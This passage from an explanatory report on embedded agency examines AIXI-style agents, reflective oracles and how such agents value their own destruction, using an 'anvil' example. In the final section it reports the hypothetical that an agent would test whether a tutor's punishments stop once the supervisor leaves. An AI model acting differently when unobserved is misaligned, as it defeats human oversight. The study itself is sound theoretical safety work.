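| 0.99 | 0.336 | 0.213 | No, so refrain |
| 0.05 | 0.909 | 0.500 | Random |
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 0.536 | Yes, so drop |

Only the middle row is consistent with the behaviour it produces, so a reflective oracle has to randomise here.

To prove that such oracles exist, Fallenstein and colleagues consider pairs of tables, one listing all the oracle's answers and the other listing every program's output probabilities. They correct each pair so that the answers fit the probabilities and the probabilities fit one more step of each program's computation. When the oracle is free to randomise, many corrections are acceptable. A generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some pair is among its own corrections, and the answers in that pair form a reflective oracle.

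Their own agents follow causal decision theory (CDT). A causal agent values dropping the anvil at 5.50 whatever anyone predicts, so it has no cycle to resolve. It needs the oracle in games such as matching pennies, where one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, because each player's best choice depends on what the other expects.

They compare their condition with *self-ratification*, a test that James Joyce and Allan Gibbard discuss for CDT. An act passes if it still has the best effects once the agent has learned that it will perform the act. The test does little to stop the agent from dropping the anvil. In the original example, the probability of dropping is 0.5 under dualism and 0.01 under physicalism. An agent that learns it will drop the anvil becomes 98% sure of dualism, and dropping then has the better effects. If it learns that it will refrain, it becomes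 66% sure of physicalism, and refraining has the better effects, so both acts pass. If the probability of dropping under physicalism is instead 0.99, neither act passes.

An oracle also doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Reverse the example, so that dualism predicts the agent's reasoning and physicalism gives each act 0.5, and let the credence in physicalism be 0.1. If dualism predicts dropping with probability 0.99, dropping is worth 10.42 and the agent drops the anvil. If dualism predicts refraining with probability 0.99, dropping is worth 1.68 and the agent refrains. Either prediction is correct once made, so two agents with the same beliefs and payoffs could act in opposite ways if they consulted different oracles. Fallenstein and colleagues prove something similar for games. They show that for every Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player gains by switching alone), some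 reflective oracle makes the players follow it.

No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) shows that a program can approximate one. The program lists all possible questions and answers the first k of them to a precision of 2^(−k). If these answers are consistent so far, it extends them; otherwise, it backtracks. Each answer eventually stops changing, but nobody can tell from the program when.

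### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

A program can approximate each of AIXI's environments from below, but not AIXI's policy. Choosing between two acts requires knowing which is worth more, and if the estimates for both keep rising, the lower one may still overtake the other. According to Meulemans and colleagues, even a program that can revise its estimates both up and down will not always settle on AIXI's choice, though such a program can settle on the choice of a version of AIXI that accepts nearly optimal acts. AIXI's hypotheses therefore omit any environment that contains another AIXI, and a joint hypothesis of the same kind can't describe AIXI's own acts.

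The standard theorems about Bayesian learning require a *grain of truth*, meaning that the mixture gives the true hypothesis some positive weight. If that weight is 0.001, the mixture's probability for what happens never falls below a thousandth of the probability that the true hypothesis assigns, so the mixture's predictions must approach the true ones. An agent that predicts its own acts but has no correct hypothesis about them loses this guarantee.

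Reflective oracles let an agent belong to the class of things it can reason about. Leike and colleagues use all programs with access to one reflective oracle as the hypotheses. They prove that this class contains both the mixture of these programs and an optimal policy for that mixture.

When a program might never produce another percept, the oracle assigns the missing probability to some percept. As a side effect, a hypothesis in this class can't represent death in the anvil case as the end of percepts. It has to describe death as something the agent would receive, such as darkness with a reward of 0 forever.

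A grain of truth does not guarantee good choices either. Leike and colleagues discuss *dogmatic priors*, which make it very probable that any departure from some policy leads to "hell", a reward of 0 forever. An agent with such a prior may follow the policy for life and never find out whether the threat was real. The prior keeps a physical agent safe if the policy is to leave anvils alone, but endangers it if the policy is to drop every anvil.

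### What joint AIXI can learn

Joint AIXI weights its hypotheses by how well they predicted both its actions and its percepts. It has no reflective oracle, so Wyeth and Hutter make no assumption about where its actions come from. They suppose an adversary chooses the actions and ask whether the agent can still learn to predict its percepts.

They adapt a result about sequences of 0s and 1s in which every second digit copies the one before it, while the digits being copied are arbitrary. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) points out that any child would soon spot the pattern. Yet it proves that for some of these sequences, the probability that Solomonoff induction, the universal mixture behind joint AIXI, gives to the copied digit never settles at 1.

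Wyeth and Hutter turn the copied digits into rewards. In their environment, the agent performs act 0 or act 1 and receives a reward equal to the act. They prove that for some series of acts, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture gives to the whole series of rewards tends to zero. Occasional, slightly uncertain predictions are enough to cause this. If the mixture gave the correct reward a probability of only 0.9 on fifty occasions, those steps alone would reduce the probability of the whole series to about 0.5%. AIXI's own mixture does better because it includes the copying environment as one of its programs, which keeps the probability of the series from falling below that program's weight, up to a constant factor.

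The conditions limit how far this result applies to a real agent. No computer program can generate the harmful series of acts, whereas the best policy in this environment is to perform act 1 every time. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose a harmful series.

Wyeth and Hutter also prove a positive result, which requires *normalisation*. The universal mixture is a semimeasure, so its probabilities for the next symbol may sum to less than 1. Normalisation divides each probability by that sum. If the mixture gives one symbol 0.6 and the other 0.1, the normalised probabilities are about 0.86 and 0.14. After this change, the predicted probability of the correct percept converges to 1 in every deterministic environment of the relevant class, whatever actions the adversary chooses. They think the result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but the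 question is open.

This theorem gives the agent little help with an anvil. It applies only to histories in which percepts go on forever, which excludes a physical agent that has crushed itself. Normalisation also discards the unassigned probability, which some authors interpret as the chance that percepts end. Suppose that after the anvil falls, the mixture assigns a probability of 0.1 to a bright picture and 0 to every other percept, leaving 0.9 unassigned. Under that interpretation, the agent has a 90% chance of dying, but normalisation raises the probability that it sees a bright picture to 1.

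### Self-AIXI

*Self-Predictive Universal AI*, by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, presented Self-AIXI at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. AIXI plans its entire future and assumes that it will act optimally at every step. Self-AIXI optimises only its next act. It predicts its later acts with a mixture of policies, which it updates on the acts it performs. It also has a separate mixture of environments, which it updates only on percepts.

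Because the two mixtures are separate, Self-AIXI can't treat dropping an anvil as evidence that its mind is safe. With p = 0.5, it values dropping at 5.50 and refrains. Its policy mixture can still represent some effects of damage, because a policy may respond to percepts. The robot with the hammer, for example, could learn that it knocks 10% of the time while its pictures are clear and 70% of the time once they are blurred. It could then count those extra knocks against the first one, whereas AIXI would plan to stop knocking.

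Catt and colleagues prove that the expected value of Self-AIXI's policy approaches that of AIXI's optimal policy as time goes on. They also tested approximations of the two agents, and Self-AIXI's did better in three environments and equally well in two. The proof relies on two assumptions:

- The mixture of policies must include Self-AIXI's own policy.
- Self-AIXI must be *sensible off-policy*. Roughly, its shortfall compared with optimal play must not be much larger after acts it would not choose than after acts it would.

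Catt and colleagues did not settle which sets of policies satisfy the first assumption. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor later used reflective oracles to provide such a set in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They think a single agent can sensibly use the same oracle to model itself and its environment, but they find it hard to justify assuming that several independent players share an oracle.

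The second assumption is harder to defend. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) calls a condition of this sort inscrutable and says it essentially assumes the conclusion. In an example he credits to a commenter called Diffractor, an agent wants to cross from one island to another. It swims well, but after jumping in it could also choose to sink. An agent that plans every step will jump, because it plans to swim, but one that only predicts its later acts may not trust itself to swim. With the anvil payoffs of 10 for staying, 11 for crossing and 0 for drowning, it jumps only if it is more than 90.9% sure that it will swim. If it starts at 90%, it stays and never learns whether it would have swum.

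The same distrust is useful when an anvil might fall on the agent, since an agent that doubts how it would behave with damaged circuits has a reason to avoid damage. But Catt and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover that case, because it assumes that Self-AIXI's rule chooses every act, and a falling anvil may stop the rule from choosing. Reaching AIXI's level of performance isn't clearly reassuring either, because no environment in AIXI's mixture can change how AIXI chooses.

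### Wyeth's self-reflective agent

Wyeth proposes an evidential agent that he calls self-reflective AIXI. It also looks one step ahead, but it uses a single mixture to predict both acts and percepts. The mixture consists of programs with access to a reflective oracle, so it can include a correct description of the agent.

One of its purposes is to handle action corruption. In an example that Wyeth attributes to Samuel Alexander, a robot cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. Suppose that staying out of those rooms is worth 10, working properly inside is worth 12 and misbehaving inside is worth 0. If the robot misbehaves on 30% of its visits, going in is worth 0.7 × 12 = 8.4. Self-reflective AIXI can learn this from its own record and stay out. AIXI still values going in at 12, because it always plans to behave properly on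 the next visit.

Wyeth divides corruption into two kinds. In a noisy situation, there is a small, fixed chance that the body performs a different act from the one chosen, and the agent takes that chance into account when choosing the best act. In an out-of-control situation, as under the no-control hypothesis, any choice is as good as another.

To show that the agent's estimates of the value of its acts converge on the true values, Wyeth assumes that corruption always leaves some fixed chance of every act. The agent therefore tries everything eventually, including dropping the anvil. If the chance of that is 0.001 at each step, a physical agent has only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 steps, so it is unlikely to survive the process that makes its estimates accurate.

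He also compares the new agent's beliefs with Self-AIXI's. When both use programs with the same oracle, each agent's mixture gives any history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other's gives it. Wyeth concludes that Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is part of its environment, while self-reflective AIXI can learn that it isn't. An agent unsure of its own nature needs this ability. But the fraction may be very small, and it helps only with long-run learning, so the two agents can still make opposite choices about the first anvil they meet.

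Wyeth hoped to prove that an agent would act almost optimally if it were nearly certain of both the true, deterministic environment and its own decision rule. He has since added a note that the proof fails because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it does not take, and he doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

Suppose an agent is 98% sure that it is a physical machine that drops anvils with probability 0.0001. It gives the other 2% to dualism, under which it drops them half the time. Given that it drops the anvil, its credence in physicalism falls to about 1%, because physicalism made that act so unlikely. Its prediction of what happens next then comes almost entirely from dualism, and it estimates the value of dropping the anvil at 10.89. This error is an overestimate, but it has the same source. Confidence about what one will do gives no assurance about what would happen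 if one did something else. A reflective oracle would correct the 0.0001 upwards to about 0.001, where the agent is indifferent between dropping the anvil and refraining, but it would not make refraining the better act.

### Universes that contain the agent

In November 2025, Meulemans and colleagues published a proposal for an agent that assigns credence to whole universes. They require the agent's mixture to have a grain of truth about the actual universe, including the agent in it. They also require a *grain of uncertainty*, meaning that the mixture gives every possible history and act a positive probability, which keeps its predictions defined for every act.

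They prove that if both conditions hold, the agent's predictions of its own acts and its percepts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. They show that reflective oracles can provide the grain of truth. They also construct an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, and prove that it exists. It is a predictor that the programs among its hypotheses can consult.

This agent's initial credences affect its acts, and its acts are part of the universe it is trying to predict. The facts it has to learn therefore depend partly on those credences. For example, a designer who changed the agent's initial credence in physicalism might change both how often it expects to drop anvils and how often it does.

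Meulemans and colleagues remark that their agents act as if their acts decide which universe they live in. If each universe is deterministic, performing an act rules out every universe in which the agent does something else. The agent therefore picks the act that leaves the most rewarding universes standing. The original figures for the anvil give four kinds of universe:

| Mind | Act | Initial credence | Payoff |
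|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Refrain | 0.495 | 10 |
| Physical | Drop | 0.005 | 0 |
| Separate | Refrain | 0.250 | 10 |
| Separate | Drop | 0.250 | 11 |

Dropping the anvil rules out both universes in which the agent refrains. Of the remaining credence, 98% is in a universe where the mind is separate, so dropping is again worth 10.78. If the agent predicted itself consistently, it would divide its credence in physicalism into 0.475 for refraining and 0.025 for dropping, and both acts would be worth 10.

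In the theory, later percepts correct mistakes made by this way of choosing, because they rule out universes that don't fit them. An agent that "chose" a universe where it wins every lottery would soon notice that it was losing. After an anvil falls on the agent, it receives a correction only if its mind has survived, so a physical agent that chose a universe where its mind is separate gets no percept that could show it was wrong.

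Convergence would help if it happened early enough. The mixture may include universes with separate minds that follow the agent's actual decision rule, and a long record of ordinary acts would favour these over universes in which separate minds choose at random. The agent would then be about equally likely to drop an anvil whichever kind of mind it had, and at p = 0.5 it would value doing so at 5.50 and refrain. The theorem doesn't guarantee convergence by any particular time, and it applies only to acts that the agent has some real chance of performing. An agent could predict its everyday behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about the consequences of an act it has never tried.

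## Putting a value on the destruction of the body

The payoff table for the anvil case gives destruction a value of 0, but this report has not yet explained why. Although AIXI cannot represent damage to the way it chooses, it can represent the end of its percepts, and its value formula assigns that ending a value even if no designer chose one.

### When a program stops giving percepts

One program in AIXI's mixture might produce percepts until the agent drops the anvil, then stop for good. That program then gives every possible percept a probability of 0. If a second program with equal weight keeps producing percepts, the mixture's probabilities for the next percept sum to only 0.5.

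Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can determine which programs give probabilities that sum to 1. The mixture therefore has to include programs whose probabilities sum to less than 1, which makes it a semimeasure.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. For an environment ν, a history h and an act a, it is

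L(h a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h a)

where the sum runs over all possible percepts e. After the first act, the agent's policy responds only to histories that end in a percept. If no percept arrives, the agent has nothing to respond to and never acts again, which they think is reasonable to call death.

They then show that this kind of death is equivalent to a more familiar one, in which the agent gets stuck in a state that never changes. Starting from an environment with missing probability, they build a second environment by adding a "death percept". This percept has a reward of 0 and exactly the missing probability, so the probabilities now sum to 1. Once it appears, it repeats forever.

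Every policy has the same value in both environments. The value of a policy is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by its discount (how much that step counts) and by the probability of the history that leads to it. Histories without the death percept have the same probability in both environments, and the death percept adds nothing to the sum because its reward is 0. An agent that maximises this sum therefore treats a program that stops producing output exactly like one that predicts darkness and a reward of 0 forever, which is why the payoff table has a 0.

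The proof needs a value formula that counts each reward as it arrives. AIXI's original formula for an unlimited lifetime counted only rewards in histories that never end, as Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *On the Computability of AIXI*. In their example, one act gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives a tiny reward, say 0.001, and the environment continues forever with no further reward. The original formula values the first act at 0, so the agent chooses the second. Meulemans and colleagues likewise observe that an agent using such a formula values only the futures in which it lives forever.

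That formula would be disastrous in the anvil case. Suppose physicalism implies that the agent's machine will wear out some day even if nobody drops anything on it. Every physical future then ends, so physicalism contributes 0 to the value of both acts, just as it did when physicalism meant having no control. The agent would therefore drop the anvil at any p below 1. Leike and Hutter's replacement avoids this by counting every reward. They adopted it mainly because it makes nearly optimal behaviour easier to approximate, and they declined to take a position on whether environments really end.

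### Moving the zero

Subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't usually change an agent's choices. If the probabilities of an act's outcomes sum to 1, subtracting 20 from every outcome lowers the value of every act by 20. But if the probabilities leave out the chance that the agent doesn't survive, the value of an act falls by only 20 times the chance that the agent survives it, so the most dangerous acts lose the least value.

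Martin and colleagues prove two theorems about this for an agent that already knows its environment and can take an action that is certain to kill it immediately. That action leads to no rewards, so its value is 0.

- If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids death. Martin and colleagues assume that at least one act has a value other than 0. Since no reward is negative, the value of that act must be positive, which makes it better than dying.
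- If rewards are always negative, the agent seeks death. Any act that might leave it alive leads to negative rewards, so its value is below 0.

They describe this as the effect of shifting rewards from [0,1] to [−1,0]. Strictly, the proof that the agent seeks death requires every reward to be below 0, because a life in which every reward was exactly 0 would have the same value as death.

Neither theorem covers an agent that is unsure what the anvil will do to it, but the calculation is simple under percept-scored mixing, where the agent's act does not change its credences. If we subtract c from the value of every continuing life and leave the end of experience at 0, dropping the anvil is worth (11 − c)(1 − p) and refraining is worth 10 − c.

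| Amount subtracted, c | Refrain | Drop, at p = 0.5 | Agent drops if p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5.50 | below 9.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 3.00 | below 16.7% |
| 9 | 1 | 1.00 | below 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.50 | below 100% |
| 20 | −10 | −4.50 | anything |

With 20 subtracted from the rewards, the agent drops the anvil even if it is certain that this will destroy its mind. If every continuing life is instead worth 90 more, the agent refrains unless p is below about 1%. Yet all these agents have the same beliefs about minds and anvils, and they agree on how much better one continuing life is than another.

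A designer can prevent the change by giving the agent an explicit death percept and shifting that percept's reward along with all the others. If the designer subtracts 20 from every reward, destruction is worth −20 and dropping is worth 0.5 × −9 + 0.5 × −20 = −14.50, so the agent refrains from dropping, as it did originally.

Valuing destruction at 0 is sometimes correct. If rewards measure how much better or worse a life is than no experience at all, an agent that can expect only rewards of −10 has a reason to want its experience to end. Martin and colleagues begin their paper with David Hume's remark that age, sickness or misfortune can make life worse than annihilation. But a designer who deducts one point for every minute a robot spends on a job probably just wants it to work faster.

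Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the effect as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself until it became dangerous. They admit that such an agent would itself be a hazard and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be difficult. The device would also depend on the agent's beliefs about itself, because an agent certain that its mind would outlive its hardware would not expect destroying the hardware to end the negative rewards.

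### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter question whether missing probability should be read as death, and know of no strong argument that it tends to coincide with a real chance of dying. In his post *AIXI with general utility functions* (2025), Wyeth adds that he does not think anyone has sufficiently justified this reading. A program may stop giving predictions because it is a bad predictor, which is not evidence about whether the agent will see anything next.

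Wyeth and Hutter's alternative is to treat missing probability as ignorance. The mixture then represents a set of ordinary probability distributions, called a *credal set*. Each distribution divides the missing probability differently among the ways the history could continue. They study a pessimistic rule for choosing with such a set, called the *Choquet integral*, which judges each policy by its worst case, as infra-Bayesian physicalism does.

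When the lowest possible reward is 0, assuming the worst continuation gives the same value as the death reading, because the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever and death is also worth 0. The two readings give different values when the lowest possible reward is not 0.

Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment is a case of this. At each step the agent chooses act 1 or act 2. The reward equals the number of the act, but act 2 has a 50% chance of ending the percepts before the reward arrives. Each step counts half as much as the one before, starting at 1/2. If the agent always chooses act 1, it gets 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which comes to 1. If it always chooses act 2, the death reading gives

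2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

so the agent plays safe. Under the ignorance reading, percepts never end and every percept carries a reward of at least 1. The worst that can follow a missing percept is therefore a reward of 1 at every later step. That adds another 2/3, and always choosing act 2 is worth 4/3. The agent now prefers the perilous act.

In the anvil case, the ignorance reading can instead protect the agent. Suppose the worst continuing life has a value of 0 under the original payoffs, and so −20 after the shift. The table also shows the effect of normalisation, with p = 0.5 throughout.

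| Treatment of the missing half | Drop, original payoffs | Drop, after subtracting 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 5.50 | −4.50 |
| Ignorance, worst continuation | 5.50 | −14.50 |
| Normalised away | 11.00 | −9.00 |
| (Refraining, for comparison) | 10.00 | −10.00 |

Under the pessimistic rule, the agent refrains from dropping the anvil in both columns. Every distribution in the credal set sums to 1, so subtracting 20 lowers the value of every act by 20 and leaves their ranking unchanged. Under normalisation, the agent drops the anvil in both columns, and would do so at any p below 1, because normalisation discards physicalism exactly when physicalism predicts no more percepts.

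The protection therefore comes from the pessimism, but Wyeth and Hutter say that reading missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. They think a philosophically justified form of normalisation might be better. The pessimistic rule has one mathematical advantage, which is that a program can approximate its values from below for suitable utility functions that are never negative. Under the death reading, this is not generally possible once some rewards are negative. In his post, Wyeth describes the work as an early conference paper without complete proofs, and as one piece of evidence that pessimism may be a natural response to ignorance.

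The ignorance reading also seems odd when applied to the anvil, because a physicalist who expects a crushed computer to have no more experiences is not ignorant of what comes next. Missing probability looks the same whether a program has got stuck in a calculation or is correctly predicting the end of the agent. An agent could distinguish the two cases by using an explicit death percept to represent being crushed and reserving missing probability for programs that fail to predict.

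Wyeth and Hutter's general framework offers another way to do this, since a designer can assign a utility to every finite history as well as every infinite one. The designer could then value destruction at −5, or 3, or an amount that depends on what the agent did before it died. Wyeth and Hutter note that values of this general kind cannot always be written as a worst case over a credal set.

Wyeth later proposed a mixture with no missing probability, in *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures* (2026), a post that he says is not peer-reviewed. The method keeps the predictions a defective program has made and fills in the rest by a fixed rule. If the program has made no predictions, the rule predicts an endless string of 0s. He suggests that AIXI could use such a mixture. AIXI's designers would then have to be careful how they encoded percepts, because the rule would fill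 in percepts for a program that stopped making predictions after the anvil fell, and those percepts might carry high rewards.

### What is life without a body worth?

So far the payoff after the anvil falls has been 11 if dualism is true. Suppose it is k instead, and return to the original payoffs, in which refraining is worth 10 and destruction is worth 0. Dropping the anvil is then worth (1 − p)k, and the agent drops it if that exceeds 10.

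| Credence in physicalism, p | Agent drops if k is above |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20 |
| 90% | 100 |
| 99% | 1,000 |
| 99.9999% | 10,000,000 |

If Huemer is right that a soul without a body is unconscious, k may be close to 0 and the agent is safe. But an agent that takes dualism seriously may also think the next life could be far better than this one. Unless the agent is certain of physicalism, some value of k will make it drop the anvil.

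This resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an eternity in heaven outweighs any earthly cost. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) calculates the expected value of such a chance using infinite numbers that obey ordinary arithmetic, so that a 1% chance of heaven is worth less than a 2% chance but still more than any finite amount. With an infinite k, the agent would drop the anvil at every p below 1. This conflicts with the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, which requires that any outcome between a better and a worse one be exactly as good as some gamble between the two. No ordinary probability of heaven is small enough to be worth exactly 10, so one has to give up the axiom or allow infinitely small probabilities.

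Finite values can cause trouble too. In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger has heard that Pascal maximises expected utility, which he measures in happy days of life. However unlikely Pascal thinks it is that the mugger will keep a promise, a big enough promise makes up for it. In the anvil case, the agent can think up such a promise itself, without a mugger.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard it is to avoid this kind of result. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. A devil offers to swap it for one that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks worthwhile. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

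"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" argues that every theory of uncertain prospects has one of three unattractive properties. A *reckless* theory recommends giving up any sure thing for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something good enough. A *timid* theory sometimes allows a person to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. Any other theory must deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. An agent that maximises expected value is reckless exactly when value has no upper limit. The proof generalises the anvil calculation. If value has no upper limit, then for any probability 1 − p there is a prize more than 1/(1 − p) times as good as the sure thing.

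The natural reply is therefore bounded utility, which puts a ceiling on how good any life can be. If no life can be worth more than K, the agent refrains whenever p is above 1 − 10/K, however good the next life is supposed to be. With a ceiling of 100, it refrains at any p above 90%, but with a ceiling of 1,000,000 it refrains only above 99.999%. The ceiling has to be fairly close to the value of ordinary life to be much use.

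AIXI's rewards are already bounded. If they lie between 0 and 1 and ordinary life gives 0.5 at every step, the best possible afterlife is only twice as good as ordinary life. On the scale of the payoff table, K is then 20, and the agent refrains whenever p is above 50%. An unbounded version might not work at all. *Comments on Pascal's Mugging*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes a result that a computable utility function gives well-defined expected utilities only if it is bounded. Without a bound, payoffs can grow faster than weights shrink. If each program of n bits has weight 2^(−n) and a payoff of 4^n, it contributes 2^n to the total, which therefore does not converge as n grows.

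Beckstead and Thomas are not persuaded by ceilings on value. They doubt that extra years of happy life are worth less and less, and they especially doubt that there is a limit on how bad things can get, since further years of a bad life do not seem to matter less than earlier ones. They also argue that an agent that uses expected utility to handle its uncertainty about value will be reckless if it gives any credence to recklessness. If so, a ceiling would not protect an agent that was only 95% sure of it.

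But the anvil case is less Pascalian than it looks. Someone who is 99% sure of physicalism has a 1% credence in dualism, which isn't tiny, and a prize 100 times as good as ordinary life isn't enormous. Beckstead and Thomas discuss ignoring very small probabilities as another way to avoid recklessness, but that wouldn't help here until p was much closer to 1.

A simpler reply is that an agent with an immortal mind can wait. If dualism is true, the agent will reach the next life anyway when its body wears out, so dropping the anvil only gets it there sooner. Suppose waiting reduces the value of the next life from k to 0.9k. Refraining is then worth 10 + 0.9(1 − p)k, and at p = 0.99 the agent drops the anvil only if k is above 10,000, ten times the earlier figure. If waiting doesn't reduce the value at all, no finite k is large enough for the agent to drop the anvil.

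This reply fails if the agent's next life depends on how this one ends. A dualist might believe that only those who drop the anvil get the reward, or that only those who refrain do. If the agent divides its 1% credence in dualism equally between these two views, and the reward is k under both, the expected rewards cancel out and it refrains. If it gives 0.6% to the view that dropping is rewarded and 0.4% to the other, it drops the anvil for any k above 5,000.

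### Growing confidence in survival

All these thresholds depend on p, and an agent's credence in danger changes over time. AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying approaches 0 in a safe environment, where percepts never end, because its predictions approach the truth. Martin and colleagues prove that the estimate also approaches 0 in a risky environment.

An agent may be unsure whether it is in the risky environment or in the normalised version, which has no chance of death. Each step the agent survives lowers its credence in the risky environment relative to the safe one, multiplying the ratio by the risky environment's chance of survival at that step. Only the agent's death could be evidence for the risky environment, but the agent doesn't update after it dies.

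Suppose the agent starts with equal credence in a safe environment and one with a 10% chance of death at each step. After it survives ten steps, the odds of the risky environment are 0.9^10 to 1, or about 0.35 to 1, so the agent's credence in it is 26%. Its estimated chance of dying on the next step has fallen from 5% to 2.6%.

Martin and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to 0 by adding up the squared differences between AIXI's predictions and those of the safe version over all time. The expected total is finite, with a bound set by the length of the shortest description of the safe version. The differences must therefore shrink to 0, and because the safe version has no missing probability, the estimate must too. The proof assumes that the true environment is computable and that AIXI gives simpler environments more weight. The result describes a limit, and few agents would survive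 long enough to get close to it. At a 10% risk of death per step, the chance of surviving 100 steps is about 1 in 38,000.

The agent is updating correctly. If 1,000 agents were split evenly between the two environments, all 500 in the safe one and about 174 in the risky one would survive ten steps. The survivors' 26% credence that they are in the risky environment matches the proportion of them that are in it. Those 174 are unlucky, because they have become less cautious without becoming any safer.

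Ordinary survival could eventually lead an agent to drop the anvil. Suppose p, the agent's credence in physicalism, starts at 0.5, and physicalism implies a 1% chance of death each day from everyday causes, while dualism implies none. Each day the agent survives is slight evidence for dualism. After 230 days, p has fallen below 1/11, and under the original payoffs the agent drops the anvil, even though nothing in those days was evidence about anvils. The mistake is having only one physicalist hypothesis. If the agent had given half its credence in physicalism to a version in which everyday life is safe but anvils are deadly, p would never have fallen below 1/3.

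Martin and colleagues also describe an environment in which one action is always safe and another, jumping off a cliff, is certain death. AIXI never jumps, so it never survives any danger, and its credence that the cliff is deadly does not change. It becomes confident that it will go on living given how it acts, but does not conclude that it is immortal. Similarly, if everyday life is safe under both hypotheses, an agent that always leaves the anvil alone keeps its original p, however long it lives.

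## Learning that the body matters without destroying it

An agent that can't safely test what a falling anvil would do to it must learn from some other experience whether its mind depends on its body. Researchers disagree about whether AIXI could learn this way, because in all its hypotheses its choices come from outside the world.

### Bensinger and Hutter

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger argues that no amount of data would teach AIXI that damage to its machine can end its reasoning. His main argument is that for any program that reproduces all of AIXI's percepts so far and then gives a special "death" symbol forever, some shorter program reproduces the same percepts and then continues with more of the same. Because AIXI favors shorter programs, it would never strongly expect an ending unlike anything it has seen. Bensinger compares this to a person who keeps getting burned and cut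 while trying to make toast. Those accidents are hardly a reason to think that the universe will end at the next attempt.

Xia replies that a series such as 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 makes it natural to expect 2 and then 0 forever. Bensinger answers that an agent's rewards don't decline so steadily before it reaches the edge of a cliff. They have gone up and down many times, and every bad spell so far has ended.

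The commenter Cyan disputes the claim about simplicity. A program that models the whole physical world already includes the machine that runs AIXI. To predict that AIXI's experience continues after an anvil crushes that machine, the program would need an exception for the machine, which would make the program longer. Another commenter, itaibn0, objects that every program must single out the machine anyway, because AIXI's percepts come from there. Cyan answers that AIXI can learn where its percepts come from, whereas immunity to damage would be an extra, false assumption.

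Neither side has a proof, and AIXI's weighting could support either. If immunity takes 10 extra bits to describe, the program in which experience ends has 1,024 times the weight of the one in which it continues. If the end of experience takes 10 extra bits to describe, the ratio is reversed.

Hutter thinks the problem will not matter in practice. According to a comment by Wyeth on Bensinger's post, Hutter expects an agent with a camera to model itself by watching what it does. When it writes on paper, for example, it can see its hand holding the pen. It could model all its hardware this way, except perhaps the part that produces and stores its choices. Hutter has also argued to Wyeth that people believed in souls for much of history and mostly got along fine, so dualism need not be fatal to AIXI either.

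The commenter dankane imagines AIXI finding a computer whose outputs always match its own choices. AIXI could make a trivial change to the computer, see its body's behaviour change, and conclude that it acts on the world only through that machine. Bensinger finds this plausible, but says AIXI would still regard the computer as a tool, like a shovel, and would be less careful with it than with something it took to be itself. Dankane replies that AIXI would at least expect to lose its influence on the world if the machine broke.

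That expectation may be enough to solve the anvil problem. The agent doesn't need to believe "I am this machine" if it believes that nothing it chooses will bring any reward once the machine is gone. Bensinger still worries that AIXI might expect to act by some other route once its clumsy body is gone, perhaps lifting heavier objects by telepathy. He points out that some people believe partial brain damage impairs the mind while complete brain damage frees it.

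### Experiments that nobody can repeat

Some of Bensinger's critics think the danger has little to do with dualism. Any agent that learns by trial and error is at risk when one error can kill it. Suppose an agent tries 20 unfamiliar things, each with a 5% chance of killing it. Its chance of surviving them all is 0.95^20, or about 36%, whatever it believes about its mind.

Bensinger had pointed to people as evidence that an agent can do better, because they don't drop anvils on their own heads. Cyan replied that children would make that kind of mistake if their parents didn't watch them. Another commenter, V_V, suggested that people survive through innate expectations and tutoring, and that AIXI could have both.

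Bensinger distinguishes between errors caused by a lack of data and errors caused by a bad starting point. A newborn who has never seen anyone get hurt can become careful later, but Bensinger thinks AIXI's starting assumptions would prevent it from doing the same. He concedes that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI did eventually arrive at a conception of death.

Xia proposes a tutor with a reward button and a punishment button, who lowers AIXI's reward a little whenever it starts to lift the anvil or goes near a volcano. Bensinger has several objections:

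- AIXI would learn to avoid what its tutor considers dangerous. If the tutor failed to notice a danger, AIXI would expect no punishment and would not avoid it.
- AIXI might suspect that there is a large reward at the bottom of a cliff. To outweigh that, it would have to expect a punishment about as large as all the reward it could still earn. With 1,000 steps left, each worth at most 1, that is a punishment of about 1,000, and fear of it might dominate everything else AIXI did.
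- AIXI would notice that punishments come from a person's hand on a button. Once the person left, it would have a reason to go back to the cliff and see whether the punishments had stopped.

Some jobs also take an agent close to danger. A robot that looks for a cure for cancer can stay away from cliffs, but one that rescues mountain climbers has to learn exactly which movements are safe, and it may not survive a mistake.

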